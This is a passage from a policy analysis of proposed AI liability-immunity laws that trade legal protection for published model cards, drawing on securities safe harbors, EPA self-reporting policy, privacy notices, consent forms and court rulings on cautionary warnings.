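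Strict liability has a limit too, because no company can pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $1 trillion of harm, *s* could not exceed 0.05 under any rule. The nuclear industry faces the same problem. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for accidents but not the harm they can do. They still think a cap could persuade AI labs to adopt rigorous safety standards, but they would have a federal body certify the labs' practices.

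Another argument is that liability discourages candour, because an engineer's test report can become evidence against the company. If running the kidney test left a record that doubled *s* to 0.4, the developer's costs would rise from $11.9 million to $15.4 million, and it would skip the test unless the results were worth at least $3.5 million to it. Immunity removes this penalty for most findings, but not for the worst ones. A protected developer that finds a severe danger and releases the tool anyway would look reckless and could lose its whole immunity, so it has a strong reason not to test for such dangers.

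Narrower rules could protect candour without blocking the patient's claim. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe a pollution rule under which the regulator reduces a fine to the extent that the company's own investigation helped to detect the violation. The company then loses nothing by investigating but still pays when it causes harm. Careful developers also already have some reason to keep good records. Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure under ordinary negligence law because it helps to show reasonable care. If they are right, immunity most benefits developers whose records would look bad.

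The third argument is that legal certainty gets useful products to patients sooner. In the example, immunity saves the developer $8.9 million, so it changes the release decision only for products that would earn between $3.0 million and $11.9 million before these costs. Each such product costs society about $70 million in care, paperwork and expected harm. A dosing tool could prevent enough errors by tired physicians to justify that cost, but a tool that valuable would probably earn more than $12 million and be released even without immunity.

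The argument is stronger for companies that fear unpredictable verdicts more than their average cost would justify. Kierans and colleagues say strict documentation rules helped innovation in aviation software by reducing uncertainty about liability. But aviation regulators audit that documentation, and the RISE Act includes no equivalent audit.

### Which developers accept

Immunity is worth most to the developers that expect to lose the most from lawsuits. Suppose a second developer's tool has only a 2% chance of causing the harm before any spending on care. Under liability, this developer would spend nothing on care and expect to pay $4 million in damages. Immunity on the same terms as before would save it $1 million, compared with $8.9 million for the maker of the more dangerous tool. A startup that a single verdict would bankrupt may also gain little, because it couldn't pay most of the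 damages anyway.

The cost of the document also varies. A developer with good test results pays little more than the cost of drafting, but one whose tool gets the dose wrong for a third of kidney patients could lose many of its hospital customers by disclosing that. Once *d* exceeds $9.9 million, the developer in the example would rather stay liable.

If a law requires honest detail, the developers with the worst news will tend to forgo the protection rather than publish. That limits what the public learns, which is Kokotajlo's worry about the RISE Act, but those developers remain liable, so they at least keep a financial reason to take care. A law that accepts vague text is worse, because any developer can publish at little risk, and those with the most to hide get immunity while revealing almost nothing.

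Customers could put pressure on developers that stay out. If hospitals assumed the worst about any tool without a model card, a developer with mediocre results would do better to publish them. This would work only if hospitals checked for a card and could tell a good one from a bad one.

### Promising less

Under an adherence clause, a developer loses immunity if it departs from its safety plan, but it still decides what the plan promises. In the example, the cheapest plan commits the developer to spending $2 million on care, which it needed to spend anyway to avoid recklessness.

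Even a careful developer has a reason to promise less than it intends to do. Suppose it plans to rerun the kidney tests before every update. If it publishes that plan and skips one test to meet a deadline, it could lose its immunity. If it never mentioned the tests, skipping one would carry no legal penalty. An adherence clause could therefore make the published plan a poorer guide to what careful developers do.

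This changes if the law sets the level of care. The developer in the example would accept any requirement below $10.9 million, because the care and the $1 million document would together cost less than liability. At $10.9 million of care, the chance of harm would be 1.1%, less than half the 2.5% under ordinary liability. In principle, immunity can therefore produce more safety than lawsuits do, if someone can specify and verify the required care.

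Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes such a bargain. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would check that developers met a heightened standard of care. Developers who met it would get protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, SB 813's sponsor. The proposal would let the private bodies compete, which could produce better methods but would also give each body a reason to attract developers with easy standards. Ball acknowledges this danger and includes safeguards against it.

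### Whether disclosure makes people behave worse

In the model, developers respond only to money. Real engineers and managers also feel some responsibility for patients, and disclosure might weaken that feeling. Someone who has warned a patient about a risk may feel freer to expose the patient to it, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) looked for this effect in an experiment with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title reports that 147 students took part. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisors" examined the jars closely and suggested values to the estimators. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed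 high.

In an experiment where advisors helped estimators guess the value of jars of money, the jars held $18.16 on average. Advisors without a conflict of interest suggested $16.48. Advisors with a conflict suggested $20.16 when it was hidden and $24.16 when a note disclosed it to the estimator. With disclosure, advisors exaggerated their own private estimates by over $7, up from $3.32. Estimators did not discount the advice enough. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and advisors earned more. A later experiment with house prices in Pittsburgh also left estimators worse off when advisors disclosed a conflict.

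Moral licensing may explain why advisors exaggerate after disclosure, but they may also do so because they expect estimators to discount what they say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Many of the advisors who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected estimators to ignore an obvious exaggeration. Participants also judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first, which supports the licensing explanation.

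The wider research on moral licensing has replicated poorly. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated 22 published studies with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. In 20% of the replications, good behaviour led to more good behaviour. None of the manipulations they list involved disclosing a conflict of interest, so the replications don't count against the coin-jar result itself, but they do weaken the case that licensing explains it.

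Companies may not behave like these students. *Preventing Disclosure-Induced Moral Licensing* (2023) comes closer to a company's decisions. Its experiment on practising board members suggests that disclosure may make people feel free to make more biased choices. Deck and Tracy studied coin-jar advisors who had reputations to protect in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make conflicts of interest worse and may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients.

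Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying. Loewenstein and colleagues think disclosure may work better when people can punish biased advisors, though they doubt this is practical where bias is hard to identify. Immunity removes one form of punishment. Still, advising someone about a jar of coins is very different from deciding whether a medical tool is safe enough to release, and the experiments are weaker evidence about developers than the financial incentives.

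### Company forecasts after 1995

American securities law offers a real-world test of whether legal protection increases disclosure. Before 1995, many companies avoided publishing forecasts because shareholders might sue if a forecast proved wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor to encourage companies to publish them. Critics feared that executives would publish overly optimistic forecasts to push up share prices (Newswise, 1998).

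*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the Act, more of them issued earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of being sued, which makes it more likely that the legal protection caused the increase. Forecast errors did not change significantly.

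The researchers' earlier analysis, which Newswise described, covered 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. The growth in forecasts came mainly from good news about the distant future and bad news about the near future. Some companies also gave more detail, such as narrower ranges for expected earnings. The critics might have predicted the extra good news, but compared with actual results, the forecasts were no more optimistic than before.

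This is fairly strong evidence that companies publish more when publishing becomes legally safer, and that the extra text isn't necessarily worse. It is much weaker evidence about how careful companies are with their products, because the 1995 Act only protects a company from claims about the forecast itself. Patients injured by a drug can still sue the company that made it. The RISE Act, by contrast, would protect a developer from claims about its *product* because it had published text. An AI law modelled on the 1995 Act would protect the developer from claims that its model card had turned out to be wrong, but would still let the patient sue over the dose.

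Earnings forecasts are also unusually easy to check. Once the company reports its results, investors can see how far off the forecast was, and an executive who exaggerated loses credibility. A hospital may never find out whether a model card's claims about kidney patients were true.

### Leniency for self-reported pollution violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy is closer to the AI bills, because it reduces the penalty for the underlying conduct. Under the policy, which the EPA has offered since 1995, a company that finds and reports its own violation can get a lower fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico explain that a fine has two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules, and the other punishes it according to the gravity of the violation. The company always owes the first part, but the agency waives the second entirely if the company found the violation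 through systematic audits, reported it within 21 days, corrected it within 60 days and took steps to prevent a recurrence.

This requires much more of a company than SB 3444 does, because the company has to fix the problem. The agency presented it as a success, announcing that about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999.

Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations companies reported under the policy, about 3,400 in 137 cases, with those in the agency's ordinary enforcement cases from 1994 to 1999. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations under the policy, compared with 17.0% in ordinary enforcement. The average proposed fine, before any reduction, was $5,674 under the policy and $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases. In one case under the policy, the telephone company GTE reported 511 failures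 to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

Paperwork violations can matter, since fire crews need to know where acid is stored. The policy also excludes violations that caused or might cause serious harm, which probably explains part of the difference. But Pfaff and Sanchirico show that the structure of the reward also favours reports of minor violations. Let *g* be the share of the fine that punishes the violation's gravity, and *q* the chance that the agency would detect the violation on its own. A company that reports avoids the gravity share but still pays 1 − *g* of the fine, while a company that stays silent can expect to pay *q* of it. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if *q* is greater than 1 − *g*.

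For GTE, *g* was 98%. GTE was excused from paying $2.38 million and owed only $52,264, so reporting made sense if it saw more than a 2% chance of detection. But if a factory's savings from not replacing its pollution filters made up half its fine, it would report only if it thought detection more likely than not.

Pfaff and Sanchirico mention other possible explanations. Companies may report small violations to draw attention away from large ones, or may fear that reporting illegal emissions would help private citizens sue them. Their data can't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, that favours the AI bargain, because the RISE Act would block many of the claims that might otherwise discourage disclosure. But the RISE Act and SB 3444 give a developer whose documents qualify the same immunity whether those documents reveal serious flaws or trivial ones. Like a company that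 reports only small violations, the developer has a reason to disclose the trivial flaws where the law lets it choose.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on their commitments to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, and if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

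The finding about threats offers some support for voluntary bargains, because it suggests that some companies act out of conviction. The finding about surveillance is harder to reconcile with immunity. A lawsuit can force a developer to hand over its test results and internal warnings, and a state that blocks the lawsuit loses that surveillance unless it sends its own inspectors. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement. Their result for facilities with poor records suggests that the bargain would have the least effect on the developers that most need to improve.

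## How documents are written when they also serve as a defence

A company that writes a warning partly as a legal defence might write it more carefully, since a vague warning may not protect the company in court. It might also list every danger its lawyers can think of, or choose wording that can never turn out to be false. Researchers have counted and compared the words in thousands of securities filings, privacy policies and consent forms, which provides evidence about which of these approaches companies take.

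### How researchers measure a text

The simplest measure is length. It can't tell a document that explains more from one that buries the important sentence under forty others.

Readability formulas estimate how much schooling a reader needs. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The standard privacy form that American banks give their customers includes the sentence "Federal law gives consumers the right to limit some but not all sharing." It has 13 words and 19 syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 6.7, so a twelve-year-old should be able to read it.

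Studies of securities filings often use the Fog index instead. It adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, and multiplies the total by 0.4. "Federal" and "consumers" have three syllables each, so the same sentence scores 11.4, nearly five grades higher. Grades from different formulas therefore aren't comparable. Neither formula measures meaning. Customers can't learn from the sentence which sharing they can limit, and reversing its word order would leave both scores unchanged.

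Boilerplate is wording so general that it could appear unchanged in another firm's document. Researchers look for it by counting the phrases two documents share. In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) list every run of three adjacent words in each document. Their similarity score is the number of runs that appear in both documents divided by the number that appear in either, so identical documents score 1.

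Suppose last year's model card for the blood-thinner dosing tool warned that "the tool may be inaccurate for some patients", and this year's replaces "some" with "kidney". Each version has six three-word runs. Four of the eight distinct runs appear in both versions, so the score is 0.5. If the developer changed that one word in a document of 6,600 words, the score would be about 0.999, although a hospital pharmacist would care about the change just as much. The score also misses paraphrase, so two companies that give the same empty warning in different words can score close to zero.

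In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (2017), Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence measure boilerplate and repetition separately. They count a sentence as boilerplate if it contains a four-word phrase that is extremely common across all companies that year. They call text "sticky" if it contains an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report.

Dyer and colleagues also measure specificity by counting references to particular people, places, organisations, times and numbers. "Wrong dose in 31 of 100 test cases" would score well, but so would a sentence giving the date and city of the developer's last board meeting. The count can't show whether a detail is relevant or true, and they acknowledge that none of their measures directly captures whether the content is useful.

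### Risk factors before and after they became compulsory

Risk factors are the section of a company's securities filings that lists what could go wrong for investors. To be protected under a 1995 Act, a company's forecast must come with "meaningful cautionary statements", and the committee that reported on the Act warned that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice". Companies could publish risk factors to get this protection, but most did not have to include them in their annual reports. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, made the section compulsory for most of them, and the protection for forecasts stayed in place.

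Nelson and Pritchard used this change to compare rewarding disclosure with requiring it. They estimated each company's chance of facing a securities-fraud class action. They then randomly sampled 181 companies that ranked in the riskiest tenth in at least one year from 1996 to 2004, and 112 that never ranked above the sixth tenth. They followed both groups until 2010.

While disclosure was voluntary, companies at high risk of being sued wrote more. Their median risk section grew steadily from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. At low-risk companies, the median never passed 600 words before the SEC's rule. The high-risk companies also revised their text more from year to year and wrote it in somewhat plainer language. Nelson and Pritchard controlled for the length and style of management's discussion of results in the same report, so the differences don't simply reflect some companies being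 wordier in general.

Even the high-risk companies reused much of their own earlier text. Their typical year-to-year similarity score was about 0.61, compared with 0.77 for the low-risk group. Two different companies typically scored about 0.01.

The 2005 rule made the groups more alike. Low-risk companies suddenly wrote much longer and more readable risk sections, though these were still typically less than half as long as high-risk companies' sections. The rule also seems to have led them to rewrite much of their text in the first year, but they soon went back to copying as much as before.

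The extra words carried some information. Nelson and Pritchard tested whether the length of a company's risk section helped predict how much its share price would swing over the following year, after accounting for its recent swings. In the voluntary years, longer sections went with larger swings for high-risk companies but smaller swings for low-risk companies. After 2005, the two groups no longer differed detectably.

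This is good evidence for one part of the AI bargain. Where the law promised protection only for meaningful warnings, the companies that most wanted protection wrote longer, fresher and more informative ones. But the promise had little effect on companies that didn't expect to be sued, which wrote substantial warnings only when the SEC required them.

High-risk and low-risk companies differ in many ways, so Nelson and Pritchard also looked at what happened when the same company's risk of being sued changed. The results were less encouraging. When the risk rose, companies added words, but there was no sign that the text became more readable or that they copied less. When the risk fell, they didn't cut the text back. Keeping an old warning has almost no downside, so companies tend to delete one only when it becomes obviously irrelevant, as warnings about the "Year 2000" computer bug did in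 2001.

### Why annual reports doubled in length

Dyer and colleagues studied the full text of 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies. The median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. The number of words in sentences repeated verbatim within the same report rose from 800 to almost 3,300. Boilerplate and sticky text roughly tripled while total length only doubled, so both took up a larger share of the report.

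Reports also became less specific per thousand words, though companies didn't necessarily remove specific facts. Adjusting for company size, complexity and other traits, Dyer and colleagues estimate that reports lost about 0.74 specific terms per thousand words each year, or about 12.5 over 17 years, against a median of 51. The reports more than doubled in length over the same period, so a typical one would have gone from roughly 1,300 specific terms to about 2,200. Some of those will be repeats, but the facts were probably still there, and readers had to get through twice as much text to find them.

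To see what the new text was about, they used a statistical method that groups words into topics by how often they appear together. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all the growth: the current value of assets, internal controls against accounting errors, and risk factors. The SEC or the body that sets accounting standards had introduced new requirements on all three. Text on these topics was also more repetitive and generic than the rest of the report.

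When a new requirement mattered less to a company, the company often responded with especially generic text. This happened less with asset values, where companies seem to have made more use of their freedom to omit immaterial information. An AI law that required the same headings from every developer could also produce generic text. A developer whose model has no plausible use in making weapons would still have to complete the weapons section, and would probably use standard phrases.

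The study gives less support to the idea that fear of lawsuits caused the growth, because the upward trend barely changed when Dyer and colleagues controlled for litigation risk. A constant fear of being sued could still explain why companies respond to each new requirement with so many words. Miller (2017), in the published commentary *Discussion of "The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure"*, advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any single finding, because the study takes such a high-level view.

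Reports kept getting longer after 2013. BloombergQuint's *10-K Company Filings Are Actually Worth Reading* puts the typical length at more than 60,000 words in 2017. It also describes research by economists at Harvard Business School and the University of Illinois at Chicago, who found that changes in a report's wording strongly predict how the company's shares later perform. When a company copies nearly everything from last year, the few sentences it changes can be the most informative. A developer's model cards might be worth reading in the same way, by comparing each version with the previous one.

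### The SEC's attempts to shorten risk factors

In 2020 the SEC tried to reduce the filler. It complained of "generic, boilerplate risks that could apply to any offering", according to National Law Review, and told companies to disclose "material" factors instead of the "most significant" ones. The amendments, announced that August, also require companies to group their risks under headings, put the generic ones at the end, and add a summary of no more than two pages if the section exceeds 15 pages (SEC, 2020).

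Risk factor sections got longer anyway. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) cites figures from Deloitte and the University of Southern California showing that S&P 500 companies' sections averaged just over 12 pages in 2020 and nearly 14 in 2024. A study of the S&P 500 in Mondaq's *Did the SEC's rule changes succeed in transforming the risk factors section?* found that 19% of companies exceeded 15 pages in the first year after the changes and 21% in the second. The SEC had expected 40% of all registrants to exceed that length, but its estimate included smaller companies, so the gap doesn't show that large companies cut their text to avoid the summary required above 15 pages.

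SEC Chairman Paul Atkins considers the change a disappointment. In a February 2026 speech, he recalled that commissioners in 2005 had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". He also called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). Ho's *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* reports that many companies responded to the 2020 rule by keeping their long lists of risks and adding a summary on top.

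Eric Juergens, a corporate lawyer at Debevoise & Plimpton, told Bloomberg Government that risk factors are "like a free insurance policy". If a company has warned about a risk, investors can't easily sue by claiming they didn't know about it. Because adding a warning takes a lawyer a few minutes and omitting one could lead to a lawsuit, the list of risk factors grows.

One remedy Atkins proposed is a public list of risks that every company faces, such as natural disasters, so that companies needn't repeat them. The other is a new safe harbor for companies that leave out the effects of publicised events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies. This safe harbor would remove a reward for publishing filler, whereas the RISE Act would reward AI developers for publishing. A legislature could combine the two ideas by protecting developers that disclose their test results but giving them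 no credit for warning that AI makes mistakes.

Investors objected. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, said that when many companies share a risk, the useful information is how exposed each one is and what it plans to do about it. The pension fund CalPERS agreed with companies that boilerplate doesn't help investors, but opposed replacing company-specific warnings with a general list. The New York City Comptroller's Office defended the threat of lawsuits itself, arguing that liability promotes reliability.

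None of this has yet changed the rules on risk factors. The SEC began a full review of its main disclosure regulation in January 2026 and took comments until 13 April (Jones Day, *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul*, 2026). On 1 September, *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) still listed general amendments to disclosure practices among the proposals the agency had yet to make. The proposal the SEC issued in November concerns executive pay (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026).

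### Privacy policies and the standard bank form

A website's privacy policy creates a different legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its published privacy promises. This makes a precise promise riskier than a statement that the company "may share information with partners", which is hard to break.

Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, collected 1,071,488 English-language policies from more than 130,000 websites, using copies the Internet Archive had saved over two decades. The policies doubled in length, and their median reading level rose by a full grade. The researchers also compared the policies with other studies' measurements of how websites track visitors. They found that even as the policies grew longer, they consistently failed to mention common tracking technologies and the outside companies involved.

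It's hard to say how much of this came from legal caution, because websites also became more complicated over those years and new laws required companies to cover more topics. Amos and colleagues found that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, had a particularly large effect on policies.

American banks can write their own privacy notices or use a standard form that eight federal agencies published in 2009. A bank that uses the form correctly automatically satisfies the rules on what its notice must contain, so the form is a disclosure-based safe harbor, and it is already in wide use. Its central table lists reasons banks share customers' information. For each reason, the bank must state whether it shares and whether the customer can limit the sharing.

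Cranor, Leon and Ur (2016), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices*, used software to read the notices of 6,191 institutions. Stated practices varied widely, even among institutions of the same type. Thousands of institutions shared personal information without letting customers opt out. They also found institutions that offered no opt-out where the law requires one, and some whose answers contradicted each other. It would be much harder to find such problems in thousands of notices if every institution had described its practices in its own words.

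Most of the wording on these forms is identical from bank to bank, so they would score very badly on a measure of boilerplate. Yet they're unusually informative, because the agencies fixed the questions and the bank has to answer them. A similar form for medical AI could require the developer to state whether it tested the tool on patients with kidney disease, how many cases it used, and how often the dose was wrong. The developer could still lie, but it couldn't avoid the question with a general warning.

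The bank form's safe harbor is also much narrower than the RISE Act's. It protects the bank from claims that its notice had the wrong contents, but not from claims about what the bank does with the information.

### Consent forms that miss their own standards

People who join medical research sign a consent form that informs them of the risks and gives the institution evidence that it disclosed them. US research rules forbid wording that makes participants appear to give up claims for negligence. The institution can use the form to help argue that a participant knew about a risk, but the form can't release it from liability for negligence.

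Medical schools have boards that review research and often supply sample wording for informed-consent forms. *Readability Standards for Informed-Consent Forms as Compared with Actual Readability* (Paasche-Orlow, Taylor and Brancati, 2003) examined the websites of 114 American medical schools and found that 61 set a specific reading-level standard, ranging from fifth to tenth grade. The schools' sample text averaged grade 10.6 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale. Among the 61 schools with a standard, the text exceeded it by an average of 2.8 grades, and only five schools met their own.

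Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but the study didn't test for it. The boards themselves supplied the text that failed, so researchers weren't evading the boards' rules. More likely, nobody ran the formula, even though a word processor could have done it in seconds. The drafters of a model card statute should expect similar failures with any standard that nobody has the job of checking.

Since January 2019, the main federal research rules have required consent forms to begin with a concise summary of the key information a person needs to decide whether to take part. Like the SEC's two-page summary, this one doesn't shorten the document that follows it. *Assessment of Length and Readability of Informed Consent Documents for COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (Emanuel and Boyle, 2021) examined the forms from four large vaccine trials. They averaged more than 8,000 words, and Emanuel and Boyle judged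 that they could be cut by more than half. The study shows that very long forms remained normal after the rule changed, but it has no earlier forms for comparison, so it can't show whether the summary requirement helped.

### What AI developers publish without immunity

AI developers have published model cards and frontier frameworks for several years without receiving immunity in return. These documents show how developers write without that incentive.

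The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of the fall came from changed questions and newly added companies, so it overstates any decline in what the same developers publish. Developers revealed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Bommasani and colleagues likewise list data acquisition, safety practices, testing before release and downstream impacts as areas where the public lacks information.

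In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. All three are American companies that face broadly similar liability law, so the law can't explain most of the difference. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy. That commercial incentive could matter more to some developers than protection from lawsuits.

Frontier frameworks also score poorly for detail. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified a level of capability at which it would pause development. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would still score only 52%. A company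 may do more than it writes down, so a low score doesn't prove that it is careless. But a framework without numbers is very hard to violate, even if a law like SB 3444 made immunity depend on following it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 grades companies' conduct as well as their documents, and no company received an overall grade above C+.

Descriptions of training data are the clearest example of how developers write about a subject that could get them sued. OpenAI used almost the same sentence to describe training data in the model cards for o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. The sentence lists information that is "publicly available on the internet", information from third-party partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. It is so general that nearly any large developer could publish it unchanged. Copyright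 owners have sued several developers over their training data, and a more precise description could help them prove their case.

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post more about training data since January 2026. The law covers twelve subjects, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. But it requires only a "high-level summary", and the developer may give the number of data points in general ranges. The law offers no protection from copyright claims, so a developer that fears them has good reason to write as generally as the law allows. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

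A developer that sells shares to the public is under pressure both to disclose its product's errors and to say little about them. If the maker of the dosing tool sold shares, it would have to warn investors about material risks in its prospectus, and its lawyers would want to mention every kind of error that might lead to a lawsuit or lose the company a customer. Its model card might contain much less about the same errors, because an injured patient could use the details as evidence. The prospectus still wouldn't help a physician much, since it would describe the danger to the company's earnings rather than to people with failing kidneys.

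### Longer, vaguer or more specific

How legal exposure affects a document seems to depend on what the law punishes. Investors sue over risks that a company left out, and risk sections have become very long. Regulators punish broken privacy promises, which favours policies that promise little. Where a description could serve as an admission, as with training data, developers tend to write only one general sentence. The evidence is best for the effect on risk sections, because Nelson and Pritchard could follow the same companies as their legal risk changed. For privacy policies and AI documents, the link to legal exposure is plausible, but no study here isolates it from other causes.

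Documents that also serve as a defence can become more specific, too. This happened among the high-risk companies before 2005, at least in the sense that their text was fresher and more informative, and on the bank form, where the agencies wrote the questions. In both cases, generic wording was not supposed to earn protection.

The RISE Act's comparison of a developer's model card with its peers' cards might not exclude generic wording. If the leading developers all publish the same general sentence, a newcomer could copy it and argue that its card is as rigorous as theirs.

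## How courts and regulators judge whether a document is good enough

If a patient sues that newcomer, a judge will have to decide whether the copied card earns immunity. American judges already make similar decisions about companies' forecasts, doctors' consent forms and employers' harassment policies. Their rulings give some idea of how good a model card would have to be.

### The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts

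Under the 1995 securities law, as the U.S. Code sets it out, investors who sue over a false forecast lose in any of these situations:

- The company identified the statement as a forecast and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results differ.
- The forecast was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to affect investors' decisions.
- The investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

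The company needs only one of them. Suppose the maker of the dosing tool sells shares to the public and forecasts that 500 hospitals will use the tool next year, but its chief executive knows that the largest hospital chain is about to cancel. If the company has published an adequate warning, the law's literal text protects the forecast regardless of what the chief executive knew. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, joined several other appeals courts in adopting this reading, according to Cooley's *Important 9th Circuit Private Securities Litigation Reform Act Case Decided Today*. Critics call the result a "license to lie", and the law review comment *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (2012) argues for a narrower reading that would protect investors.

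Congress made the rule so that a judge could end a case early after reading only the warning. Investors need internal emails and testimony to find out what an executive knew, and collecting them costs so much that a company may settle a weak case to avoid it.

The Act has limits that the AI bills lack. It applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still punish a company for a dishonest forecast. It also excludes forecasts made in an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. Companies don't share forecasts in those offerings, which Rose finds unsurprising in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*. This fits the earlier evidence that legal protection encourages companies to publish. The Act is more lenient than the RISE Act in that it doesn't require companies to update their forecasts.

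### What makes a warning "meaningful"

Courts had a similar rule before 1995, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which a good enough warning could protect against liability for a mistaken prediction. The Seventh Circuit decided *Harden v. Raffensperger Hughes & Co* (1995) three months before the Act. Firstmark, a financial company, had sold $20 million of notes and then gone bankrupt. It had told investors about its plans to restore profitability and its application for federal insurance, and had warned that neither was certain to succeed. The investors sued the outside firm that Firstmark had paid about $80,000 to help check and prepare the offering document, alleging that the plans didn't exist and that Firstmark knew the application was hopeless.

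The court let the case continue because the existence of a plan is a fact, and a warning about the future can't excuse a false statement of fact. By the same reasoning, if a model card included the sentence "we test every update on kidney patients, but results may vary" and the developer had run no such tests, the caveat about results wouldn't protect the developer.

Predictions are harder to judge. Baxter, a maker of medical products, forecast strong growth for 2002, but its shares fell from $43 to $32 when its second-quarter results disappointed. In the Seventh Circuit's *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), investors alleged that Baxter had concealed the closure of the plants that made its cheapest dialysis products and a sterility failure that cost it more than $10 million. In its defense, Baxter cited its long list of disclosed risks, which included interest rates, competition, manufacturing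 capacity and product testing.

Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the statute's requirement of meaningful cautions "is not itself meaningful". A warning that all businesses are risky clearly fails. Baxter's list was better because it mentioned the company's own products, but if that were enough, any company could list its lines of business and say that each might have problems, without disclosing which one was likely to fail. The court decided that a company must name the principal risks it faces when it makes the forecast, but doesn't have to predict what will actually go wrong, attach probabilities, or publish details that would mainly help its rivals.

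A judge can't tell from the list alone whether it names the principal risks. Baxter had left its warning unchanged after the plants closed and after the sterility failure, so the court suspected that the list omitted the most important risks and let the investors seek Baxter's internal records. That is a sensible way to find out, but it denies companies the early dismissal they wanted from the safe harbor. A judge reading "may be inaccurate for some patients" on a model card would face the same choice, because only the developer's test results could show that kidney disease was the main danger.

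*Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a Second Circuit case, involved another warning that stayed the same while the risk changed. In May 2001, American Express executives learned that the company's portfolio of high-risk debt was deteriorating and that nobody could yet say how badly. Later that month, the company reported that it had lost $182 million on this debt in one quarter, and forecast substantially lower losses for the rest of the year. The report warned of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector", the same warning the company had used since at least January. In July, it announced a further loss of $826 million.

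The court found the warning too vague. Even on a generous reading, it amounted to little more than a statement that investors would lose money if the portfolio got worse. American Express still won, because the investors hadn't alleged enough to show that executives knew the forecast was false. The chief executive had reportedly been "stunned" in July by an estimate of $400 million in losses.

The court did not decide whether a warning can be meaningful if it omits a major risk that the company knows about. The committee behind the Act had told judges to require warnings about realistic risks but not to examine the speaker's state of mind. The court saw no way to decide which risks were realistic without asking what the company knew, and suggested that Congress give further direction.

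The RISE Act takes better account of what a developer knew, because its exclusion for recklessness applies even if the model card is good, and good faith wouldn't protect a developer whose card is bad. But judges would still have to recognise a bad card by reading it, which is the difficulty in *Asher*.

### Which warnings judges and regulators fault

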